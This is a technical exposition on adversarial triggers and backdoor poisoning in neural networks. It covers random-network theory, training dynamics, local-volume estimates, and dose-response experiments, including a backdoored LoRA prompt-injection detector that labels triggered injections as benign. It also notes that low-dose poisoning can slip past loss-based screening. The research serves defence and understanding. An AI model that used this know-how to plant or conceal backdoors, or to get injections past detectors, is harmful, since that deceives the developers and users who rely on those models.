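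A 6 by 6 patch of values chosen in advance contributes a random amount with the same standard deviation of 0.19. It works on at least half of the photographs only if it contributes 1 or more, which has a probability of about one in 20 million. The aimed patch's success rate falls sharply as the patch shrinks, to only about 70% of photographs at 5 by 5 pixels and almost none at 4 by 4. These sizes do not apply directly to real models, because neighbouring pixels in real photographs resemble each other and trained weights are not independent.

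### Flipping bits in random deep networks

For bit strings, the same contrast between chosen and random changes appears in the work of De Palma and colleagues on wide random ReLU networks. The inputs are strings of $n$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. They report that the nearest string with a different class is at an average Hamming distance of at least

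$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi \ln n}}.$$

The theorem behind this figure applies in the limit of large $n$, with hidden layers wide enough for the Gaussian-process approximation. Let $z$ be the size of the score at the starting string, in standard deviations. The expected number of differently classified strings at distance $a\sqrt{n/\ln n}$ tends to zero if $a$ is below $z/(2\sqrt{F'(1)})$ and to infinity if $a$ is above it. $F'(1)$ measures how quickly the scores of two inputs become less similar as the inputs move apart, and for ReLU it is at most 1. Averaging over $z$ gives the formula above. An expected number that tends to infinity does not prove that a typical network has such a string, since a few unusual networks could account for it, so the simulations are needed as evidence about typical networks.

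A linear classifier gives the same constant. Of its $n$ weights, the largest $\sqrt{n}$ or so that push the score away from zero have size about $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$. Flipping one of these bits moves the score by twice that amount, so it takes about $\tfrac{z}{2}\sqrt{n/\ln n}$ flips to bring a score of $z$ to zero. This is the theorem's threshold when $F'(1) = 1$.

A second theorem states that when bits are flipped in random order, the average number of flips before the class changes is at least a fixed share of $n$, but it does not specify the share. De Palma and colleagues give a heuristic argument for $n/4$. When the score has variance 1 and $F'(1)=1$, each flip changes the score by a random amount with variance $4/n$, so after $n/4$ flips the accumulated change is as large as the score.

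They tested both results on networks with two hidden layers, using 1,000 random networks for each input length and one random string per network. They searched for a nearby string with a different class by repeatedly flipping the bit that moved the score furthest towards zero. The distances fitted the formula with a constant of 0.405, compared with the predicted $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. When they flipped bits at random, the class changed after about $0.33n$ flips, where $n$ is the input length. For a 784-bit input, changing the class therefore takes about 4 flips chosen by the search or 260 random flips.

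Because the step-by-step search could miss a closer string with a different label, they compared it with an exhaustive search on shorter inputs. For 100-bit strings, the exhaustive search found a single flip that changed the label in 38.3% of cases, and the step-by-step search found one in 35.8%. If labels were independent and random, the nearest string with a different label would usually be one flip away, and random flipping would take two flips on average to change the label.

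### Small perturbations in random deep networks

Several theorems prove that small aimed changes exist. Most of the proofs show that, for an input of norm $\sqrt{d}$, a random network's score is of order 1, the score's gradient has a norm of at least some constant, and the gradient hardly changes within a region around the input whose radius is much larger than 1. The network is almost linear in that region, so a step of order 1 along the gradient changes the sign of the score.

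The theorems differ mainly in which networks they cover:

- Daniely and Schacham proved the result for fully connected ReLU networks of constant depth, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before.
- Bubeck and colleagues covered networks with one hidden layer. For ReLU, the layer must be somewhat wider than the input but not exponentially wide. They showed that a single gradient step is enough.
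- Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, allowed any constant depth, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest.
- Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed many other activation functions. They only needed the network to be nearly linear along the gradient.
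- Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the result to convolutional networks of constant depth with smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. For convolutional ReLU networks, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that small perturbations exist, but with a weaker bound on their size.

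Bartlett and colleagues also proved that depth matters, because a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a power of $d$ computes an almost constant function. Such a network has no adversarial examples but is useless as a classifier.

These theorems assume nothing about the data except a condition on the input's size. Each holds for any fixed input, with high probability over the weights. Daniely and Schacham note that most inputs from any distribution therefore have a small adversarial perturbation. But each input may need a different one, so the theorems do not prove that a trigger exists. Only the remark about the shared direction in two-layer networks shows that one does.

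### Converting Hamming distance to Euclidean distance

Flipping one bit changes its value by 2, so $h$ flips have a Euclidean norm of $2\sqrt{h}$. Random flipping takes $0.33n$ flips, or a norm of about $1.15\sqrt{n}$. This matches the linear result that a random direction needs a norm of order $\sqrt{n}$.

For the nearest boundary, 4.33 flips out of 784 bits have a norm of about 4.2. This norm grows roughly as $n^{1/4}$, whereas the theorems give a norm of order 1 at any dimension. The results are consistent because a bit can change only by 2, while the theorems allow every number to change by a small fraction. De Palma and colleagues suggest that both of their results carry over to continuous inputs if squared Euclidean distance replaces Hamming distance. That works for random changes, but for the nearest boundary it would give a distance of order $n^{1/4}$ (apart from logarithms), which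 the later theorems rule out.

The total absolute change is a better measure of the distance to the nearest boundary. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd's next paper, *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020), proved that this change must be at least of order $\sqrt{n}$, and its Euclidean norm at least of order 1, apart from logarithmic factors. The bit-string result fits the first bound, and the adversarial-example theorems match the second. In both cases, an attacker who knows the weights must change a share of the input of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, while random changes must affect a constant share.

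The same paper also limits the fixed-pattern rate for wide random networks, including networks with convolutions and skip connections. The probability that a path of length $r$ in a fixed direction from $x$ crosses the boundary is at most

$$\frac{2Mr}{\pi(\|x\| - r)}.$$

For fully connected networks, $M = 1$. With $\|x\| = 55.4$ and $r = 1$, the limit is 1.2%, about twice the exact linear figure. Since this limit holds for each input, the expected share of inputs that a fixed pattern moves to another class is also at most 1.2%. The probability that it moves at least 90% of them is therefore at most about 1.3%. Pooling merges neighbouring positions, which raises the limit. Reducing a 32 by 32 grid to 4 by 4 gives $M = 8$ and a limit of 9% per input.

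### Trained networks

Training can move inputs farther from the decision boundary or closer to it. In their bit-string paper, De Palma and colleagues trained 400 networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, with an average test accuracy of 98.8%. For random strings, the nearest differently classified string was still about 4.33 bit flips away. In a smaller set of trained networks, the distance was 10.5 flips for correctly classified test digits and only 2.3 for misclassified ones.

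In the robustness paper, training on digits left the distance from real images to a boundary roughly unchanged, while training on two groups of CIFAR-10 classes reduced that distance by a factor of about three. The researchers suggest that digits are easier to place far from a boundary because they all have the same black background and fill the picture in similar ways.

Some theory also covers patterns that work on many inputs to trained networks. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on well-separated clusters of data. They proved that gradient descent with very small steps produces a network that is accurate but can be fooled by a perturbation much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$. The same perturbation works across test inputs and trained networks because it depends only on the data distribution. Training does not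 find a robust two-layer network, although one exists for the same data.

A similar result holds when all the training data lie in a subspace. Training then changes a first-layer neuron's weights only within that subspace, and the remaining part keeps its random starting value. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions on the number of dimensions outside the subspace and the number of active neurons, moving along a single direction outside the subspace can change the network's label for any data point.

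Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) found in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that the decision boundary of trained deep networks curves in the same way along certain directions for many different images. They proved that small universal perturbations exist under this condition, so near-linearity is only part of the explanation for shared patterns in real models.

### The two rates by trigger size

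In the linear case, a random pattern of norm $r$ shifts all scores by the same amount, which is normally distributed with standard deviation $s = r/\sqrt{d}$, as in the additive model. If every photograph outside the target class is at distance $D$ from the boundary, the fixed-pattern rate is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $D\sqrt{d}/r$. A search over all patterns of norm $r$ succeeds whenever $r > D$.

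The table uses 3,072 numbers per picture. A distance of 1 is typical of a random classifier, and the other two values reflect the threefold decrease on CIFAR-10 and the roughly 2.5-fold increase on digits:

| Norm of the pattern | Share of the picture's norm | Fixed-pattern rate, $D = 1/3$ | Fixed-pattern rate, $D = 1$ | Fixed-pattern rate, $D = 2.5$ | Search rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ | $10^{-76}$ | below $10^{-400}$ | 1 |
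| 5.5 | 10% | 0.0004 | $8 \times 10^{-24}$ | $10^{-138}$ | 1 |
| 11 | 20% | 0.05 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-36}$ | 1 |
| 28 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.02 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 |
| 55 | 100% | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.006 | 1 |

The fixed-pattern rate is practically zero for small patterns, but it is extremely sensitive to the distance from the boundary. The search rate depends mainly on whether the size limit exceeds a threshold. This threshold is $D$ when a pattern may change all $d$ numbers, and it rises to about $D\sqrt{d/m}$ when the pattern may change only $m$ of them. The fixed-pattern rate for a given norm is the same in both cases.

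The fixed-pattern figures, like the additive model, are based on the assumption that training has not changed the classifier's response to the pattern. That assumption is more plausible for random noise than for a yellow square.

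## Whether training preserves the rates set at initialisation

The rates calculated for random networks apply to trained networks only if gradient descent produces the networks that fit the training data in roughly the same proportions as random sampling would. Random sampling here means repeatedly drawing random weights and discarding every network that mislabels a training photograph. The prior over functions then determines what share of the remaining networks respond to a yellow square. Developers use gradient descent instead because this procedure would practically never finish on a real training set.

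### The claim and its weaker forms

Let $S$ be the training set and $P(S)$ the total prior probability of all functions that fit it. The draw-and-discard procedure produces a fitting function $f$ with probability

$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

which is the Bayesian posterior. Let $P_{SGD}(f \mid S)$ be the probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method with small random batches, ends at $f$. If the two are equal, training preserves the rates exactly.

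According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample from the posterior if the noise from its random batches were equally strong in every direction, did not change as the weights moved, and had the right overall size. Scherlis and Belrose point out that in practice the noise is stronger in directions where the loss is steeper, and they think SGD probably does not sample from the posterior in real networks.

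They prefer weaker versions. In one, training lands in each separate low-loss region in proportion to the region's prior probability, but may favour some places within it. Another compares two groups of networks, $A$ and $B$, that both have low training loss:

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log \frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \log \frac{d_A}{d_B}$$

The left side refers to trained networks. $\mu_0(A)$ is the probability that random initial weights fall in $A$, and $d_A$ is the average factor by which training has changed the density of networks there. The weak claim is only that the volume term, which contains $\mu_0$, is still larger than the density term when training ends.

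The weak claim is enough to explain why trained networks generalise if the volume ratio is thousands of orders of magnitude, but it is too loose to predict how often they respond to triggers. The additive model's fixed-pattern rate is about one in a thousand. The weak claim allows the density ratio between accurate networks that respond to the pattern and accurate networks that don't to be anywhere from 1/1,000 to 1,000, so the rate after training could be anywhere from one in a million to about one half.

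### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two probabilities function by function. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They defined the network's function as its labels on 100 test images, so there are $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, possible functions that fit the training set.

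Researchers trained a network with SGD a million times from different random weights, stopping each run when it classified all the training data correctly, and counted how often each function came up. They then estimated the Bayesian posterior by drawing a million samples from the Gaussian-process approximation for wide networks. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for an individual function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

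The two probabilities were also strongly correlated for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a text network on film reviews, and several variants of SGD. They matched less closely in some of these experiments, which required a further approximation of the posterior.

The agreement is weaker for rare functions, and triggers are presumably rare in clean models. About 2.3% of the SGD runs found a function that never appeared in the million Gaussian-process samples, while only 0.04% of those samples gave a function that SGD never found. SGD therefore seems to reach unusual functions more often than the posterior predicts, although some of the difference may come from the Gaussian-process approximation.

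None of the 100 test images carried a trigger, so two networks that differed only on stickered digits would have counted as the same function. Adding 100 stickered images to the test set would let the experiment measure the fixed-pattern rate. But a network with a working trigger would get most of the added images wrong, and the comparison does not cover functions with so many errors. Mingard and colleagues could calculate posterior probabilities for such functions, but SGD produced them too rarely for their frequency to be measured, and they only conjecture that the agreement continues.

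They also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, but this is unlikely to hold for stickered images, because they share the sticker's pixels.

### Guess and Check

The draw-and-discard procedure is feasible with a tiny training set. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) call it Guess and Check in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that networks that generalise well take up more of weight space than equally well-fitting networks that generalise badly, so almost any search method finds the good ones. With very small training sets, they found that search methods without gradients reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. They also showed that bad networks exist by altering the loss in a toy example to produce networks that fit 11 training points and failed on five test points.

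Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced part of this result to the starting weights. They generated 2,000 small convolutional networks with SGD and 2,000 with Guess and Check, all of which correctly labelled 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew each initial weight uniformly between $-1$ and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With a standard initialisation, accuracy rose to 96.3% for SGD but hardly changed for Guess and Check.

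A network with large initial weights produces large scores, so once it labels every training image correctly, its loss and gradients are already small and SGD practically stops. Guess and Check is unaffected, because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU layer by the same positive number does not change which class has the highest score. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These already fitted the training images perfectly, but further training improved nearly all of them on test images. This is good evidence that SGD does not sample fairly from the fitting networks, at least with so few training images.

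The SGD networks had larger margins, meaning that their inputs were farther from the decision boundary, as estimated by dividing each score by the steepest gradient found in the data. As with the linear classifier, a larger distance sharply lowers the fixed-pattern rate, but a search can still succeed with a proportionally larger pattern. If the difference in margins persists with realistic training sets, the fixed-pattern rate at initialisation overestimates the rate after training. The surplus of rare functions in Mingard and colleagues' experiment suggests an error in the other direction. Neither experiment included a trigger, so the net effect is unknown.

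Guess and Check cannot show whether training preserves the initial rates in real classifiers, because it would have to draw too many random networks. If a random network's labels were coin tosses, finding one that fits 16 images would take 65,536 draws on average, and each further image would double that number.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, and proves that Guess and Check generalises worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. It also proves that Guess and Check generalises worse than gradient descent when the model is wide. In Peleg and Hein's earlier experiments, however, width made little difference to Guess and Check, and depth made it generalise worse. How closely random sampling resembles training apparently depends on the design of the network and the task.

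*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives a result more favourable to random sampling. It considers weights drawn uniformly, within a fixed range, from all those that fit $n$ training examples. If a small ReLU network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can explain the data, a random fitting network of width $W$ and depth $D$ has an error rate of at most about $wdWD/n$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is because the large network can contain the small one in a great many ways, which together take up far more volume than the networks that fit the data but generalise badly. With $m$ corrupted training labels, the bound becomes about $W(wD+m)d/n$.

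The theorem shows that randomly sampled networks that fit the training data can be accurate, but it doesn't show that SGD resembles random sampling. It also covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data. If that source contains no stickered signs, a network could misread every stickered sign and still satisfy the bound.

### Measuring the volume around a trained network

For larger networks, researchers estimate the volume around a network they have already trained. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, did this for a ResNet-18 that reads house numbers in street photographs. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 97.1%. To get a network that fitted the training set but generalised poorly, they added a loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. This network also labelled every training image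 correctly, but its test accuracy was only 28.2%.

They moved away from each network in 3,000 random directions and recorded the distance at which the loss passed 0.1. The estimated volume around good networks was at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than around bad ones. The difference is this large mostly because there are so many dimensions. In a network with 270,000 weights, a region that is 9% wider in every direction has about 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume.

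Scherlis and Belrose adapted the method. Instead of the loss, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the altered network's predicted probabilities are from the original's. They estimate local volume as follows:

1. Take the trained weights as the centre, and choose a set of inputs and a cutoff, usually a divergence of 0.01 nats.
2. Draw a random direction in weight space, and find by repeated halving how far the weights can move that way before the divergence passes the cutoff. This distance is the radius $r$.
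3. Convert the radius into a volume. For ordinary volume in $n$ dimensions, this means multiplying $r^n$ by the volume of a ball of radius 1. For the probability under the initialisation distribution, add up that distribution's density along the line instead.
4. Repeat for many directions and average.

The average is correct in principle, but with any practical number of sampled directions it comes out far too small. The power $n$ makes it depend almost entirely on a few exceptionally long directions, which random sampling almost never finds.

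An invented example shows the size of the error. Let the region be an ellipsoid in a million dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. A ball of the same volume has a radius of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. A random direction has about equal components along the short and long axes, and its radius is

$$r \approx \left(\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1^2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{10^2}\right)^{-1/2} \approx 1.41.$$

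The short axes limit how far one can go. The underestimate is 3.16/1.41 raised to the power of one million, or about 350,000 orders of magnitude, and a few thousand more directions would barely change it.

Preconditioning makes the sampler choose directions near the long axes more often, then divides by a factor that corrects for this bias. In the example, shrinking the long axes tenfold turns the ellipsoid into a ball, where every direction has the same radius, so one measurement is enough. In a real network the axes are unknown, so Scherlis and Belrose used the running averages of squared gradients that Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, keeps for each weight. Weights with small squared gradients can usually change a lot without affecting the output.

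One can also compare preconditioners without knowing the true volume, because the larger of two estimates is almost certainly the better one. The estimator is never negative and is correct on average, so by Markov's inequality the chance of overestimating by $m$ orders of magnitude is at most one in $10^m$.

The figure of one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ for Pythia 31M comes from the preconditioned method, with the model's behaviour compared on 20 passages of text. The figure's accuracy is unknown. The model's local volume dropped quickly at the start of training and then shrank smoothly.

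Scherlis and Belrose also compared two ConvNeXt image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally and the other was "poisoned" in the same way as the house-number classifier, to fail on held-out images, with no trigger or target class. For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger local volume. Its volume fell below the clean network's only at around 30,000 steps, when its performance on held-out images also became much worse.

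Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) came closer to data poisoning in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* by adding mislabelled images to the training set, again without a trigger. They started with 6,000 correctly labelled digits or 5,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The volume was noticeably smaller once mislabelled images made up about 3% of the set, with exceptions on CIFAR-10 when there was little poisoning.

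A single rule covers all the wrong labels of stickered images, so an inserted trigger may shrink the volume much less than these experiments suggest. More correct data also shrinks it. Fan and colleagues found that the largest radius for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 is roughly proportional to the number of training images raised to the power $-0.234$. For a network with a million weights, ten times as much data would then lower the estimated volume by about 234,000 orders of magnitude, whereas specifying one small patch would lower it by six or seven. An auditor therefore can't treat an unusually small volume as a sign of tampering.

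### From a volume ratio to a base rate

The fixed-pattern rate depends on the total volume of all accurate networks that respond to the pattern, and these networks may occupy many small regions. The rate therefore can't be found by comparing the local volumes around two classifiers, one with an accidental trigger and one without, because each measurement covers only the surroundings of a single network. On tasks such as modular arithmetic, Fan and colleagues found that training sometimes ended in a smaller region than others they knew of. Their explanation is that the small regions may be so numerous that together they have more volume.

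If the inputs used to measure behaviour are all plain photographs, a neighbourhood can contain both networks that respond to the sticker and networks that don't. Separating them requires including stickered photographs.

The fixed-pattern rate depends on the density ratio as well as both total volumes. The density ratio is how likely training is, per unit of volume, to produce a trigger network relative to any other network. If the volume ratio is 1/1,000 and the density ratio is 10, the odds are 1/100 and the rate is just under 1%. If the density ratio is 1/10, the rate is about one in 10,000.

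Scherlis and Belrose suggest instead measuring the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. This volume is almost exactly the probability that training produces that behaviour, and it already includes the density ratio. For small networks, it is simpler to train many and count those that respond to the pattern. If the fixed-pattern rate is one in a thousand, 100,000 training runs should give about 100 such networks.

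### Weights that training never changes

Some initial weights survive training whether or not SGD samples from the posterior. A neuron $i$ in the first layer of a fully connected network adds up the pixel values $x_j$ multiplied by weights $w_{ij}$. Let $z_i$ be this sum. For one training image, the gradient of the loss $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\, x_j.$$

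If pixel $j$ is zero in every training image, this gradient is always zero, so gradient descent by itself never changes the weight. The weight's Bayesian posterior also equals its initial distribution, because the training data contain no information about the weight.

Scherlis and Belrose found several such pixels, which no validation image used, in a small set of handwritten digits. A trigger drawn in the black border around a digit could consist entirely of these pixels. Its effect on the first layer would depend only on the initial weights, but the trained later layers would determine how that effect changes the score. The additive model's assumption that a pattern keeps its initial effect is therefore only partly right, even for such a trigger.

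Common preprocessing can also break the condition. If developers subtract the average brightness from every image, a black pixel has a constant nonzero value, and its weights receive gradients.

A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so no pixel has its own weights, and a gradient from one place changes the response everywhere. Some directions in a filter can still go untrained. For instance, if a classifier with red, green and blue inputs is trained only on grey photographs, the three inputs are always equal, so gradient descent never changes the part of a first-layer filter that responds to differences between colours. A yellow sticker activates that part, so the initial weights affect the response to it.

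Weight decay removes these leftovers. It is a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In plain SGD with learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, a weight without any gradient is multiplied by $1 - \eta\lambda$ each time. With a learning rate of 0.1, a decay of 0.0005 and 78,200 steps, the share left is

$$(1 - 0.00005)^{78{,}200} \approx e^{-3.91} \approx 0.02.$$

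This number of steps corresponds to 200 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128. The result depends strongly on the settings, as these calculated values for the same number of steps show:

| Training settings | Share of the initial weight left |
|---|---|
| No weight decay | 100% |
| Learning rate 0.01, decay 0.0005 | 68% |
| Learning rate 0.1, decay 0.0001 | 46% |
| Learning rate falling from 0.1 to 0 along a cosine curve, decay 0.0005 | 14% |
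| Learning rate 0.1, decay 0.0005 | 2% |
| Learning rate 0.1, decay 0.0005, momentum 0.9 | about $10^{-15}$% |

Momentum carries part of each update into later steps. A momentum of 0.9 multiplies an update's total effect by ten, so almost nothing of the initial weight remains.

In the additive model, shrinking the leftover weights reduces the spread $s$ of a pattern's effect, while training on the photographs maintains the margin. If these weights keep 68% of their initial size, a margin of $3s$ becomes 4.4 times the new spread, and the fixed-pattern rate drops from 0.00135 to about five in a million. If they keep 2%, the margin is 150 times the new spread and the rate is practically zero. In that case, an attacker who searched for the best pattern on the unused pixels would need one 50 times as strong as before, and the limited range of pixel values would usually rule that out.

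## How many poisoned examples create a trigger

In the additive model, a pattern's effect on the score keeps its random starting value or shrinks if no training photograph contains the pattern. Poisoning adds photographs that contain it, such as stop signs with a sticker and the label "speed limit". Each one pushes the sticker's effect upwards, and once that effect exceeds the margin on most photographs, the model has an inserted trigger. We can then ask how likely the trained model is to respond to the trigger if an attacker poisons $k$ of $N$ training examples.

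### Doses in experiments on classifiers

Early experiments used high poisoning rates. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), which compares the settings of published attacks, lists rates of 10%, 30% and 50% for Gu and colleagues' BadNets experiments, and rates as low as 0.5% for some later attacks.

Even very simple models learn a trigger when the poisoning rate is high. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports tests of models including logistic regression and random forests on pictures of digits and clothing. At poisoning rates from 5% to 20%, the attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100% in every condition, and accuracy on digits without the trigger never changed by more than 1.2 percentage points. Because the attack succeeded even at the lowest rate, these tests don't show how few poisoned examples are enough to create a trigger.

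Abad, Tajalli and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates, training 11,120 backdoored image classifiers with 0.5% to 2% of the training images poisoned. On CIFAR-10, that is 250 to 1,000 images. They started from networks already trained on other photographs and mostly retrained only the last layer. When the trigger was a square patch, they also varied its size, position and colour.

The ASR generally rose with the poisoning rate, but the size of the patch mattered more. In one comparison, a ResNet trained with 1% poisoned images had an ASR of 40% when the patch was 6% of the image's width and over 90% when it was 8%. The best position varied. On Tiny ImageNet, patches in the corners mostly failed while patches in the middle worked. Black patches in the corners of digit images had little effect because those corners are usually black anyway. This fits the additive model, in which correctly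 labelled images that contain a pattern reduce its effect.

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared attacks on a common platform and found that even a single pixel often gave an ASR above 95%. The small patches in the 2023 experiments may have failed because most of the weights were frozen. AlexNet had an ASR near zero when only its last layer was trainable, and began to learn the trigger once more layers were trainable. Class balance may matter too. *RPP* (2026) reports an ASR above 95% at a poisoning rate of 0.3% on data with very uneven class sizes.

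In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured part of a dose curve example by example. He fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on 546 examples to recognise prompt injections (texts that try to override a system's instructions). The trigger was a reference to a specific internet standard, and the poisoned examples taught the model to label injections containing it as benign.

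Without poisoning, the phrase had an ASR of 1.7%, less than the 8.3% of injections that the model missed when the phrase was absent. Ten poisoned examples left the ASR at 1.7%. Lelle then trained three models at each dose from 15 to 24:

| Poisoned examples | Mean ASR | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31% | 9 points |
| 17 | 39% | 8 points |
| 18 | 46% | 14 points |
| 20 | 73% | 17 points |
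| 22 | 69% | 22 points |
| 24 | 94% | 6 points |

With 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training set, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 100%. At intermediate numbers of poisoned examples, the ASR depended heavily on the random choice of examples, their order and the starting weights. The number needed also depended on the model and the trigger. With five poisoned examples, a version with 7 billion weights reached 58%, while the smaller model did not respond to the trigger at all. A longer trigger made of common words averaged 79% with 25 examples.

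### Why a small dose can be enough

An invented example extends the additive model to poisoned training. Let $h$ be the sticker's effect on the score, $M$ the margin it has to overcome, and $q$ the probability that the model currently gives to the target class for a stickered photograph. Training uses a learning rate $\eta$, batches of $B$ photographs and the usual logistic loss. The sticker's pixel values have a squared norm of $r^2$, and no clean photograph activates the weights that respond to them. Each time a poisoned photograph comes up, gradient descent raises the effect by

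$$\Delta h = \frac{\eta}{B}\,(1-q)\,r^2.$$

A 3-by-3-pixel sticker has 27 colour values, so $r^2 = 27$ if each has size 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128, one showing raises $h$ by at most 0.021. Overcoming a margin of 5 takes about 284 showings, allowing for the fall in $1-q$ from almost 1 to one half. A single pass through the data therefore requires 285 poisoned photographs, 20 passes require 15, and 200 passes require two.

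Few poisoned photographs are needed because they all change the same few weights in the same direction, and no clean photograph reverses the change. A 6 by 6 sticker has four times the squared norm of a 3 by 3 sticker and needs to be shown a quarter as many times. This is consistent with the experiments, in which patch size had a strong effect. The numbers would differ in a real network, which has later layers and is usually trained with momentum and weight decay.

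The factor $1-q$ may also explain why clean-label poisoning needs more examples. If the stickered photograph really shows a speed-limit sign, the model may soon give that class a probability of 99%, and each further training step on the photograph then has only a hundredth of the full effect. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested two clean-label attacks with the trigger on 10% of the target class and found ASRs of only 48% and 2%, so it raised that share to 50% for its main tests.

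In their 2021 paper *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues gradually increased the weight of the poisoned examples in the training loss and measured how the model's response to the trigger changed. Models learned the trigger faster if they were more flexible, if the poisoned share was higher, or if the trigger was larger or more visible. With some settings that limited the model's flexibility, the backdoor failed while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed high.

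### Room for a trigger

The invented example assumes that some weights respond to the sticker and to nothing else in the training data. Manoj and Blum's *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, also from 2021, turned this idea into a general condition. It considers sets of inputs that never occur in ordinary data, such as all stickered stop signs. The memorisation capacity is the largest number of non-overlapping sets of this kind that models of a given type can label in any combination while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly.

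A linear classifier shows how this works. Suppose all ordinary inputs $x$ lie in an $s$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space, and $u$ is a direction of length 1 at right angles to that subspace. The weights $w$ have no component along $u$. Adding $c\,u$ to the weights leaves every ordinary score unchanged, but an input with the pattern $r u$ now gets the score

$$(w + c\,u)\cdot(x + r\,u) = w\cdot x + c\,r.$$

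A large enough $c$ gives all patterned inputs the same label, and the sign of $c$ determines which label. There are $d-s$ independent directions of this kind, so the capacity is at least $d-s$. For a linear classifier trained on grey photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with three equal colour values per pixel, the capacity is at least 2,048. If ordinary inputs instead fill a solid region of the whole space, any tilt of the decision boundary mislabels some of them, so the capacity is zero.

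Manoj and Blum proved that no backdoor attack can succeed when the capacity is zero. When it is at least one, an attack exists, and the number of poisoned examples it needs depends on the complexity of the model class and the desired ASR, not on the number of clean examples. This supports the idea that a fixed number can be enough, but their general bound is too loose to give a useful estimate of that number. For a linear classifier with 3,072 weights and an ASR of 90%, the bound is around 30,000 poisoned examples, ignoring constants.

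The trigger must also be learnable from examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that training that inserts a trigger through poisoned labels is itself a method for learning the trigger condition, so an attacker can't use poisoning to insert a condition that no efficient method can learn. In tests, language models with 7 to 9 billion weights learned a condition that depended on one secret position in the input, but did no better than chance on a condition of the same form with a cryptographically hard key. For learnable conditions of varying complexity, a defender with correctly labelled examples needed about as many to reconstruct the condition as the attacker had needed to insert it.

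### When training fits the poisoned examples

Li, Lyu and colleagues observed in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) that networks fit poisoned examples much faster than clean ones, and faster still when the attack is stronger. They used this difference to remove poison by training briefly, setting aside the examples with the lowest loss, and then training the model to unlearn them.

The invented example suggests that this head start depends on the number of poisoned photographs. If 500 of 50,000 photographs are poisoned, the first pass includes 500 poisoned showings, more than the 284 needed. If only five are poisoned, the model would need 57 passes, and by then it would have fitted most of the clean data. The experiments in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* also support this. Its defence trains a separate branch of the network to absorb the backdoor, and the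 branch did so faster at higher poisoning rates. A developer who screens the training data for examples with unusually low early loss could therefore miss an attack that uses few poisoned examples.

### Count or fraction

The invented example doesn't include the size of the training set. With a fixed number of passes, the model sees each poisoned photograph equally often whether there are 50,000 clean photographs or 5 million. If developers instead fix the number of training steps, the model sees each photograph fewer times in a larger data set, so the poisoned fraction matters. Most experiments on image classifiers vary the poisoning rate on a data set of fixed size, so the number and fraction of poisoned examples rise together and their effects can't be separated.

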